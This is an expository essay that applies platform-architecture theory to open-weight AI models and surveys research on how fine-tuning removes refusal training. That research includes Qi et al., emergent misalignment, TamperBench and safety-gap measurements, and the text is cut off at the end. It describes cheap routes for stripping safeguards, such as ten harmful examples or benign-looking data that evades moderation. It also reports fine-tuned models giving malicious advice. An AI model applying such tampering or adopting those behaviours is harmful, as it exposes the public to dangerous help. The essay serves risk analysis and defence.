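# Which safety properties of an open-weight AI model can be fixed at release: Baldwin and Woodard's stable core and variable periphery

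## Stable core and variable periphery, and how they apply to a downloadable model

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Alibaba's Qwen models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. A hosted model stays on its developer's or a provider's servers, and outsiders use it through a controlled connection. The most advanced open-weight models tend to trail the leading proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so the difference between the two classes is increasingly one of control.

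Developers build safety properties into models before release. For instance, a model may refuse to help with a crime, or contain little information about dangerous biology. After release, other people train the model further, attach extra parts and connect it to other software. Only some safety properties survive these changes. To predict which ones will, a developer needs a way to describe what later users can change.

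In their research on product design, Carliss Baldwin and C. Jason Woodard distinguished the stable core of a platform from its variable periphery. They wrote about computers, software and other products and made no claims about AI, so applying their terms to a released model needs its own justification.

### Platforms and their interfaces

Product developers, strategists and economists all spoke of "platforms" but seemed to mean different things: the shared parts under one firm's product line, a system of products from many firms, or a market where two groups of customers meet. In *The Architecture of Platforms* (2008), Baldwin, of Harvard Business School, and Woodard, then of Singapore Management University, argued that all of these share a single underlying architecture. The platform itself consists of components that remain stable, while other components, the complements, vary from one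 user to the next or over time. Interfaces are the rules by which the two kinds of component connect and affect each other.

In the book-chapter version of their paper, Baldwin and Woodard (2009) defined a platform as a set of stable components that allows variety and change elsewhere in a system by limiting how the other components can connect. The management scholar Annabelle Gawer (2014), in *Bridging differing perspectives on technological platforms*, quotes their division into "stable core components and variable peripheral components" and judges it the most advanced attempt to say what is unique about platform architectures. A games console, for example, stays the same for years while its range of games changes, and every game has to follow the same rules for reading the controller and drawing on the screen.

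Baldwin and Woodard ranked the interfaces among the most stable elements, more stable even than the interior of the core. Interfaces are stable because outsiders have to react when they change. The manufacturer can redesign the chip inside the console without involving game developers, as long as old games still run, but if it changes the rules for reading the controller, every developer has to rewrite their code. Gawer describes the interface as the visible information that outsiders must know, which hides the complexity behind it. One example is the x86 instruction set, the list of operations that programs can call on in most personal computers. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), it has lasted for more than four decades while engineers repeatedly replaced the designs underneath it.

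Baldwin and Woodard concluded from this ranking that whoever controls the interfaces controls the platform and its evolution. Complements reach the core only through the interfaces, so whoever writes the interfaces decides what outsiders can build and can rework the interior without asking anyone. The conclusion doesn't hold for a downloadable model, because outsiders have another way to reach the core.

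Gawer distinguishes platforms by how open their interfaces are. Inside a firm, only employees see an interface specification. Across a supply chain, selected partners see it, and on an industry platform such as the iPhone with its apps, outside developers in general can. The owner of an industry platform need not know beforehand who those developers will be, since they identify themselves by producing something compatible. Gawer also criticizes the engineering view of platforms, which Baldwin and Woodard share, for treating the structure as given. That view explains innovation in the modules around a core, but not much about how the core itself changes.

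### Dependence on a grid

Baldwin and Woodard described three ways of drawing a platform: network graphs, layer maps and design structure matrices. The matrix suits safety questions best because it records dependence between components. It is a square grid with the same components listed down the side and along the top. A mark usually means that the component in that row depends on the component in that column, so changing the column component can cause a change in the row component. Baldwin and Woodard printed a matrix for the operating system OpenSolaris with 12,080 rows and columns.

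In *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry*, Baldwin (2017) uses a smaller pair of grids to compare two designs for a computer made of a drive system, a main board, a screen and packaging. In the integral design, marks lie all over the grid, and any change to the screen affects the board. In the modular design, a short list of design rules comes first. Each of the four blocks depends on those rules and on its own parts, and almost no marks connect one block to another.

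Baldwin then supposes that engineers redesign all four parts, each with even odds of a $20 improvement or a $20 loss, and that two turn out better and two worse. The buyer of the integral computer must take everything or nothing and gains zero. The buyer of the modular one keeps the two good parts, rejects the bad ones and gains $40. She generalises this in a formula for the value V of a platform system:

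V is proportional to P × [E max(a₁, 0; k₁) + E max(a₂, 0; k₂) + …]

P equals 1 if the user has the platform and 0 otherwise. Each term in the brackets stands for one optional complement. Designers make k independent attempts at it, each with an uncertain value a, and the user keeps the best one, or none if all the values are negative. If each attempt is equally likely to be worth +20 or −20, the user gains 10 on average from one attempt, 15 from two, and a little over 19 from five.

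Baldwin takes this as a reason to welcome variety and even wild experiments among the complements, provided they don't harm the platform. The same arithmetic is less reassuring when applied to safety, because the formula counts only the value to the person who chooses. A version of a model that will explain how to make a nerve agent may be worth a lot to the one person who wants it, but the formula leaves out the people who would be harmed. And because users keep the best of many attempts, a safeguard on a released model has to withstand the most successful modifier, even if the average one does badly.

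Baldwin and Woodard also asked which components an architect should retain when outsiders supply the complements. Baldwin (2022) points to the strategic bottleneck, a component that is both essential to the system and unique. Woodard (2008) used the established term "architectural control points" for the parts of a system with particular strategic importance, and noted that few authors had tried to define it. Both were concerned with competitive advantage. For safety, the question is which component a developer must retain for a given safeguard to stay in force. A company that publishes its weights has given others the essential component, but it keeps its name, its next model and any services it sells around the current one. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes, for example, that Alibaba charges customers to run on its cloud the same Qwen models that they could download.

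### What a model consists of

A language model consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture is a fixed arrangement of calculations. It takes in text as rows of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers that multiply and add, and outputs a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The weights are the numbers the layers multiply by, and a large model has billions of them. A training program sets them by comparing the model's prediction with the word that came next and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words.

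Architecture and weights together make up the stable core. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, cites the usual definition of a foundation model, a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Such a model is almost by definition a platform in Baldwin and Woodard's sense.

Prompts, tools, plug-ins and filters surround the core and do not change the weights. A prompt is the text that a user or an application gives the model, including standing instructions that the end user may never see. A tool is an outside program that the model can call, such as a web search or a command line, and a plug-in packages tools for easy installation. A filter checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it recognises as harmful; a filter that is itself a model is called a guard model. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* compares the arrangement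 to a processor and its programs. The same weights can be used to write code or translate a letter, depending on the prompts and tool descriptions, just as the same chip can run a word processor or a simulation.

Fine-tuning is harder to classify as core or periphery. It continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, changing a table of weights W to W + ΔW. The resulting derivative model belongs to the variable periphery by its role, as one of many versions that outsiders make for their own purposes, but it physically takes the place of the core. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites an August 2026 count by the hosting site Hugging Face of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models alone.

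An adapter keeps the change to a model in a separate file. In the common kind called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the person modifying the model leaves the weight table W untouched and trains two thin tables, B and A. The model then computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 for the same table holds 131,072, less than one per cent as many, so it takes little computation to train and is easy to share. While it is kept separate, an adapter resembles an ideal complement because it is small and detachable. But anyone can add BA to W, save the sum and distribute it as an ordinary set of weights, and the new file doesn't show what came from the core and what came from the adapter.

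Data from image-generation services show how fast the periphery changes. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports a weekly similarity of 0.696 for base models, on a scale where 1 means that the set of models did not change. The popularity of requests turned over by 54.5 per cent within twelve hours. Most adapters (786, or 89.8 per cent) attached to no more than two base models, while five attached to eighteen or more. Those five are the study's "core", a different sense of the word from Baldwin and Woodard's. The figures come from one kind of model, but slow-changing base models combined with fast-changing demand are what their theory would predict for a platform.

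A model's weights resemble Baldwin's integral computer more than her modular one. The same weights encode grammar, chemistry and any tendency to refuse harmful requests that the developer has trained into the model, and no interface separates the three. Baldwin warns that a modular design can fail when designers separate parts without understanding how they depend on one another. Someone who fine-tunes a model to draft French contracts may weaken its safeguards without meaning to, and experiments have found that fine-tuning on harmless data can have this effect.

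### One model, hosted and downloaded

Comparing the same model before and after its release shows what release changes. Suppose a company has trained a chat model and first offers it as a hosted service with a filter. The grid needs six components. The interface is the set of rules for connecting to the model. The developer's weights are the copy that the company trained and keeps. The weights in use are the copy that produces a given answer. The filter screens requests and replies. Outsiders contribute prompts and tools, and they may also contribute training, meaning any fine-tuning or adapter they make.

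**The hosted model** (each row depends on the columns marked x)

| | Interface | Developer's weights | Weights in use | Filter | Prompts and tools | Outsiders' training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | · | | | | | |
| Developer's weights | x | · | | | | |
| Weights in use | | x | · | | | |
| Filter | x | | | · | | |
| Prompts and tools | x | | | | · | |
| Outsiders' training | | | | | | · |

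The first four rows belong to the company, the last two columns belong to outsiders, and the cells where they cross are empty. Outsiders can write any prompt and connect any tool, and they may well trick the model into a bad answer, but nothing they build alters the weights or switches off the filter. The company can replace the weights at any time. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* gives the example of GPT-4, whose programming interface stayed the same through successive updates to its weights. This fits Baldwin and Woodard's ranking, in which the interface is more stable than the interior of the core.

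The grid simplifies in two places. Application builders adjust their prompts to a particular model's habits, so an update can disrupt those prompts even if the formal interface has not changed. A stricter version of the grid would therefore mark prompts in the weights column. Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service, which would add a mark in the last column of the third row. The provider still runs that training on its own machines and can inspect the data, though detecting harmful data that a customer has deliberately disguised is still an unsolved problem.

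Now the company publishes the weights, together with the filter, and a user installs both on a private computer.

**The same model, downloaded**

| | Interface | Developer's weights | Weights in use | Filter | Prompts and tools | Outsiders' training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | · | | | | | |
| Developer's weights | x | · | | | | |
| Weights in use | | x | · | | | x |
| Filter | x | | | · | x | |
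| Prompts and tools | x | | | | · | |
| Outsiders' training | x | x | | | | · |

Two marks now appear in the region that was empty. They show that the weights in use depend on what outsiders do to them, and that the filter runs only if the outsider's own application calls it. (The new marks in the bottom row are the ordinary kind, because anyone who trains an adapter has to fit it to the architecture and weights that the company published.) The row for the developer's weights has not changed. The company's file is as stable as before, and anybody can check a copy against it number by number. But this stability guarantees only the contents of the original file, and the version that answers a given question on a given machine may be different.

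The interface remains stable after release, and may become more stable, because thousands of adapters and programs now rely on the architecture and file format, and anyone who changes these loses compatibility with the rest. But this stability no longer gives the developer any control. The company cannot close an account, limit the number of requests or withdraw a function, since users need no connection to the company. Baldwin and Woodard tied control of the platform to control of the interfaces, and this holds for a hosted model. Publishing the weights gives users direct access to the core, so the interface helps those who wish to cooperate coordinate their work but does not restrain anyone else.

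Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, in work on the hidden structure of complex systems, cite research that defines core subsystems as tightly coupled to the others and peripheral ones as loosely coupled. A hosted model's weights are core whether the test is coupling or stability. Once the model is downloaded, its weights are still tightly coupled, since every answer depends on them, but they are no longer stable. The developer is then in the same position as the system architects described in Woodard's *Modeling Architectural Strategy Using Design Structure Networks* (2007), who lack full control of the design process and must anticipate what other designers will do.

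Some arrangements fall between the two grids. In a split deployment, the developer releases some layers of the model and keeps the rest on a server, so nobody can run the whole model without a connection to that server. Hardware locking ties a model to certified machines. Homomorphic encryption would let a developer distribute an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. All three preserve part of the empty region, but none is ready for a leading model. Attackers can often reconstruct small hidden portions of a model, locking requires specialised hardware, and current encryption frameworks handle models with tens of millions of weights, while large models have billions. These are not strictly open-weight releases, because users cannot run the full model independently.

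### Why released models are hard to manage

That survey of halfway arrangements comes from *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which sets out sixteen unsolved technical problems. The paper first explains why open-weight models are distinctly hard to manage, and its reasons closely match the features that distinguish the two grids.

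Users can remove any safety tool that lies outside a downloadable model. Developers of hosted models rely heavily on such tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, observes that the deployer of a closed model can surround it with content filters and controls every point of access. Casper and colleagues consider filters well worth publishing alongside open weights because well-meaning users will want them. However, they also say the filters are trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

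The second difficulty is tampering, meaning any alteration of a model's weights or internal activations that makes a safeguard fail, whether or not that was the aim. Fine-tuning is the best-studied form. Others include pruning, which deletes weights; merging, which combines two models; and quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. People routinely make these changes for innocent reasons, but some make them to disable safeguards. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically for that purpose, and report that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The November update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes numerous open-weight models fine-tuned for harmful tasks, and calls the technical methods for reducing such risks immature.

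Release is also irreversible. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can take down its own page, but the copies users have downloaded remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the impossibility of recalling weights as a defining feature of open-weight releases.

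Nobody can centrally monitor how a downloaded model is used, because requests to it cross only the user's servers. The provider of a hosted model handles every request, so it can verify customers' identities, watch for misuse and enforce its rules. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, in several jurisdictions, which lets a single participant insert a hidden fault and makes it hard for investigators to establish who is responsible for the damage.

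Open release also has benefits, which these authors acknowledge. Independent researchers could study DeepSeek's R1, a model close to the leading ones, because they had its weights. Wide access spreads power as well as risk, and the Singapore Consensus warns that keeping some models closed might significantly hinder open science or concentrate large amounts of power. Open release doesn't restore a removed safeguard, but it lets many more people examine the model, even though the developer can no longer see how it is used.

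### Three questions for any safeguard

Comparing the two grids suggests three questions to ask about every training method, release, safeguard and law: which component carries the safety property, how difficult it is to remove, and who besides the person modifying it can notice or respond.

Outside observers often cannot tell which part of a system carries a safety property. Suppose a model gives no useful reply when asked how to culture a dangerous virus. A filter may have blocked the question, the model may have been trained to decline although its weights contain the answer, or the weights may not contain the answer at all. If a filter blocked the question, the protection disappears when the filter is removed. The other two explanations both concern the weights, but a trained refusal is a matter of propensity (what the model tends to do when asked), while missing knowledge is a matter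 of capability (what it is able to do). Fine-tuning can change a propensity without teaching the model anything, whereas missing knowledge has to be supplied from somewhere. Casper and colleagues point out that a search tool can supply it while the model is running, so a model can provide harmful information that its weights do not contain. A safety property of the core alone can therefore fail once somebody adds to the periphery.

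Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so practical methods can at best make this onerous. If they are right, no property of a released model is fixed unconditionally, and it is more useful to ask whether a property survives a stated amount of effort to modify the model. Researchers usually measure that effort in fine-tuning steps, each of which makes one small correction to the weights. Current methods have consistently failed within dozens of steps. Researchers who propose new defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but when other teams attacked the defences, the best result that Casper and colleagues could find was several hundred steps.

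The same authors estimate that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they leave open whether obtaining suitable training data would delay an attacker longer. Once one person has removed a safeguard and uploaded the modified model, others need only download it. Making a safeguard too expensive for amateurs to remove therefore gives little protection if a single expert is willing to pay for the attack and share the result.

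A figure for tamper resistance, the effort needed before tampering defeats a safeguard, is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and such tests are rare. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the technical reports for the leading open-weight models, they knew of only one model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. The Singapore Consensus still described the practice as uncommon in August 2026, and said that nobody yet knows how to estimate rigorously the worst a model might do under realistic tampering. A defence that holds against one kind of fine-tuning can fail when the learning rate or data set changes. Any figure for tamper resistance is therefore an upper bound set by the best attack so far.

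The third question matters most where the first two have discouraging answers. If a safeguard is easy to remove, its value depends on whether somebody else finds out and can act. The provider of a hosted model can do both, but once a model is downloaded, the people able to detect a change may not be the ones able to act on it. A researcher may be able to tell from a published derivative's weights alone which model it descends from, but has no power over it. A hosting site can delete the file if someone points it out among hundreds of thousands. A cloud company can close the account of a customer who runs it, but may not know what the customer's machines are computing. Gawer's innovators identified themselves because they had products to offer on the platform. Someone who modifies a model for private use has no reason to publish anything, and if they run it on a home computer, there may be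 nobody else in a position to notice.

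## Refusal training in released chat models

Most developers who publish a chat model first train it to decline harmful requests. This safeguard is in the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets it without installing a filter or connecting to the developer. But since 2023 researchers have repeatedly found that a little further training weakens or removes it, sometimes unintentionally. Although refusal training appears to be part of the stable core, it may not belong there.

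### How a model learns to refuse

A chat model starts out as a base model, pretrained on trillions of words. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. A base model can complete a passage about chemistry, but it may follow a question with more text of the same kind instead of answering it, and it does not refuse consistently.

The developer then fine-tunes the base model on example conversations. Most show a helpful answer to an ordinary request, and a small share show a refusal of a harmful one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the recipe for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The recipe uses 2.1 million examples at this stage, and 10,957 of them (about 0.5%) come from one of its safety data sets.

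*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes this step as a single quantity L that training makes as small as possible:

L = α × Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) × Σ ℓ(harmless request, helpful answer)

Here ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired reply. If that probability is 1 per cent, ℓ is about 4.6; at 90 per cent it is about 0.1. Lowering L therefore makes refusals more likely after harmful requests and helpful answers more likely after harmless ones. α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two sums. A larger α puts more weight on safety but may make the model less useful.

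Preference training usually follows. The developer supplies two replies to the same request, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta put safety examples into both stages and tracked two error rates. The violation rate is the share of replies that break the safety policy, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model declines. To limit false refusals, Meta included borderline prompts, which resemble harmful ones but should be answered. Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own replies and training reinforces those that score well. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained its o3 model to refuse but later trained GPT-5 Thinking to give "safe completions", an approach that focuses on whether the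 answer is safe.

The formula for L does not measure what the model knows. The first sum shrinks once a refusal becomes the probable reply, whether or not the weights still encode the answer. Casper and colleagues add that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Refusal training thus changes the model's propensity to answer but leaves its capability in place. Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that whether a chat model refuses depends largely on one pattern in its internal activations. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven categories of refusal and found distinct patterns for them, with safety refusals resembling one another more than they resemble refusals for lack of ability.

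### Losing refusals by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested what happens when ordinary users fine-tune a chat model. They used Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which can be downloaded, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that customers could fine-tune through a paid service. They trained each for one pass on popular datasets of harmless instructions and answers, then gave it 330 harmful instructions from eleven categories that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies with the worst grade.

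| Model | Harmless training data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

The formula for L suggests why. Fine-tuning on harmless data uses only the second sum, so it does not penalise changes that make refusals less likely. Qi and colleagues offered two explanations along these lines: the model may forget its earlier safety training, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 19.7 per cent with 500 safety examples added to Alpaca and 22.1 per cent with 1,000, both far above the original 5.5 per cent.

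Refusal training could be deliberately undone with very few examples. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. Llama-2's rate reached 50 per cent after ten examples (five training steps) and about 80 per cent after fifty examples. Another set of ten examples contained no toxic content, and none of the moderation tools that the researchers tried flagged it, yet it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 87.3 per cent. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the attacks before publishing. OpenAI could change its fine-tuning service in response, but Meta could not change the copies of Llama-2 that people had already downloaded.

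These models are now old, but the problem remains. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely degraded a model's safety, and points out that a filter for toxic data cannot catch examples that contain nothing toxic. Harmless fine-tuning doesn't always do such damage. In a benchmark from November 2026, described below, eight newer models trained on good answers showed almost no rise in bad behaviour. How much safety a model loses depends on the data, the model and the training settings, and someone who adapts a model for a narrow purpose may never check. Qi and colleagues imagine a developer who turns a chat model into a tutor for high-school students, trusts its original safety training, and doesn't find out that the tutor now answers harmful questions unrelated to the curriculum.

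### Narrow training with broad effects

Besides removing a model's refusals, fine-tuning can change its behaviour in other ways outside the training task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw. The model wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

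Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight kinds of bad advice, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not have the effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model they had trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to spot by reading through a data set, produced slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

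Loss of refusal training can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. They then compared the models' internal activations before and after fine-tuning. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced such answers. They interpret this to mean that narrow training strengthens a kind of character the model had already learned to imitate from its pretraining text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues for a similar explanation using open models.

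The effect can be large in downloadable models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 26.8 per cent of the time after training on bad medical advice, 34.5 per cent after risky financial advice and 27.3 per cent after advice on extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent.

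Researchers disagree about how common this misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained twelve open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became more misaligned in both training runs, and both have more than 200 billion weights. Larger models were more susceptible overall, with a correlation of 0.67. The models tended to learn the task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early could avoid the misalignment while keeping on average 93 per cent of what the model had learned about the task.

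Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, reached a different result with a benchmark they call EMERGE. They trained eight open models on thirteen narrow data sets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and help with dangerous requests. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice would not score as broadly misaligned for giving more of it. For each behaviour they computed

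Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model gave deceptive answers to half the questions before training and three quarters afterwards, Δ would be 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and data sets, Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. It was 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, and it had no clear relation to model size. Ministral's score may partly reflect lost ability, because its results on general tests fell by almost seven percentage points.

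The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The largest model in EMERGE has 70 billion weights, so EMERGE didn't test the range in which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect. Schreiber and Goldstein also relied mainly on insecure code, which produced less misalignment than bad advice in Wang and colleagues' experiments. This difference in data probably explains why EMERGE found large shifts in models of a size that had seemed safe. The adapters may have had little ability to change Qwen3.8-27B, which has an unusual architecture. They changed the attention component, which relates words to one another, in only 16 of its 64 layers. The model's score is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand other kinds of training.

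### Why fine-tuning is not a separate module

People who fine-tune a model usually want to change one skill. But as in Baldwin's integral computer, a change made for one purpose can affect everything else, and testing the new skill won't reveal the damage.

Keeping the change in a separate adapter doesn't prevent this. All 104 fine-tuned models in EMERGE used adapters, and Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work that produced emergent misalignment with adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible. For a table of 4,096 rows and columns, such an adapter holds 8,192 numbers. Although the adapter file can be separated from the model, someone whose adapter improves one skill and weakens refusals has to keep both effects or give up both, unless further training can separate them.

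Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code by training on about 200 harmless examples, and Schreiber and Goldstein's early stopping often prevents it. Both remedies depend on somebody testing broadly for behaviour outside the task. Many studies use the same eight open-ended questions from Betley's work. In EMERGE, the models trained on insecure code scored zero on these questions even though discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the Δ scale, so a modifier who used only those questions would have missed the problem.

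### TamperBench

If a model withstands tampering in a single experiment, it may be resistant, or the attempt may have been weak. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set out to compare models under the same conditions in *TamperBench*. They tested 21 downloadable models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including base models, chat models and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attacks.

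Each model underwent nine kinds of tampering. Two represent accidents and fine-tune the model on harmless text, either in full or with an adapter. Three train the model on harmful answers, using full fine-tuning, an adapter, or a French translation of the answers to test whether damage carries over between languages. Three more are forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful data with the kind of wording people use to trick chat models. The ninth manipulates the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

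Hossain and colleagues measured safety with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests in which another AI model grades each reply. A refusal scores 0, and more specific and convincing replies score closer to 1. They measured usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects. For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning method, they tried 40 combinations of settings and reported the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. A model that had scored 45 per cent, for example, would still have to score at least 40.5 per cent.

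Without that limit, the results would be misleading. When the researchers looked only for the highest harmfulness, the MMLU-Pro score of one version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59 per cent to 18 per cent. Such a model may agree to every request, but its answers are unlikely to help anyone do serious damage.

No model passed. For all 21, at least one kind of tampering produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 within the usefulness limit. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst case lay between 0.86 and 0.90. The methods that train on harmful data differed only modestly in their average effect:

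| Kind of tampering | Mean harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, "competing objectives" | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning on harmful answers | 0.82 |
| Adapter trained on harmful answers | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, "backdoor" | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful answers in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, "style modulation" | 0.76 |

The attack on internal representations had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Harmless training did less damage than harmful training but still raised the scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.35 for the two harmless methods and 0.85 for the malicious ones. The benchmark reports the worst of 40 attempts, so 0.35 is a worst case for accidental damage and is higher than a typical user should expect.

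The Qwen3 chat models ended up slightly less harmful than their base versions. Across the malicious methods, the chat version of Qwen3-4B averaged a harmfulness score of 0.76 and the base version 0.84, and the other Qwen3 sizes differed in the same direction. In the Llama family, however, the chat versions ended up more harmful than the base versions, most clearly in the smallest model. Their refusal rates were similar, at least at 8 billion weights, but the chat versions wrote more detailed and persuasive answers, apparently because they had learned to follow instructions well. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before any tampering and reached 0.90 afterwards.

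Small models can appear more resistant than they are. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, but they refused at nearly the same rate, 12 and 10 per cent. The smaller model scored lower mostly because its harmful answers were poor. The five versions with added defences generally did no better than the original. TAR, a method for training models to resist modification, was a partial exception. It lowered the worst case but made the model much less useful.

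Meta trained the chat version of Llama-3-8B, but not the base version, to refuse harmful requests. After malicious tampering, both versions refused about 10 per cent of such requests, so Meta's safety training no longer had a measurable effect on the refusal rate.

Hossain and colleagues tested only two larger models, with fewer methods. Training an adapter on 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, so size gave no protection. The scores depend on the grader. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's malicious average was 0.85 under the first grading model and 0.76 under a second, though the differences between the Qwen and Llama families were the same under both. Changes in safety and usefulness were also largely independent of each other, so a user who fine-tunes a model and checks only its performance on general tests learns little about whether it still refuses.

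### How the danger grows with model size

If stripped models of every size comply, the harm they can do depends on what they know. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured compliance and knowledge separately. For compliance they wrote 1,111 dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks, and counted how often a model answered. For knowledge they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions that are harmless in themselves but cover related science. They read each answer from the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D, so even a model inclined to refuse still received a knowledge score. Then they multiplied:

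effective dangerous capability = knowledge score × compliance rate

The safety gap is the difference in this product between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

On the biology questions, Llama-3 models scored from around 55 per cent with 1 billion weights to about 85 per cent with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards barely changed these scores, but it raised the share of dangerous questions the models answered from typically less than 5 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. The largest model's effective capability would be about 0.04 at 5 per cent compliance and about 0.81 at 95 per cent, where the smallest model's would be about 0.52. In Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, the gap in effective capability between the original and stripped versions also widened with size.

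With safeguards in place, effective capability stayed roughly constant as the models grew. A developer who tests only the finished chat model could therefore release larger and larger models and see no increase in danger, while capability kept rising for anyone who removed the refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested these models with their safeguards removed.

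The study's ranking of models by size is more convincing than any single absolute value. A model that guessed at random would get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so the measure overstates what small models know. Passing a test on related science is also much easier than guiding someone through the production of a weapon, and a model may be less accurate on the dangerous questions than on the harmless ones. The study covers two model families with ordinary safety training. Its ranking fits TamperBench's finding that small models give worse harmful answers even when they refuse no more often.

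Removing the safeguards by fine-tuning worsened the models' answers to harmless trivia questions. An AI judge rated them 10 to 30 percentage points lower, though the drop was smaller for larger models. A second removal method, which involves no training, left answer quality almost unchanged.

### What refusal training still does

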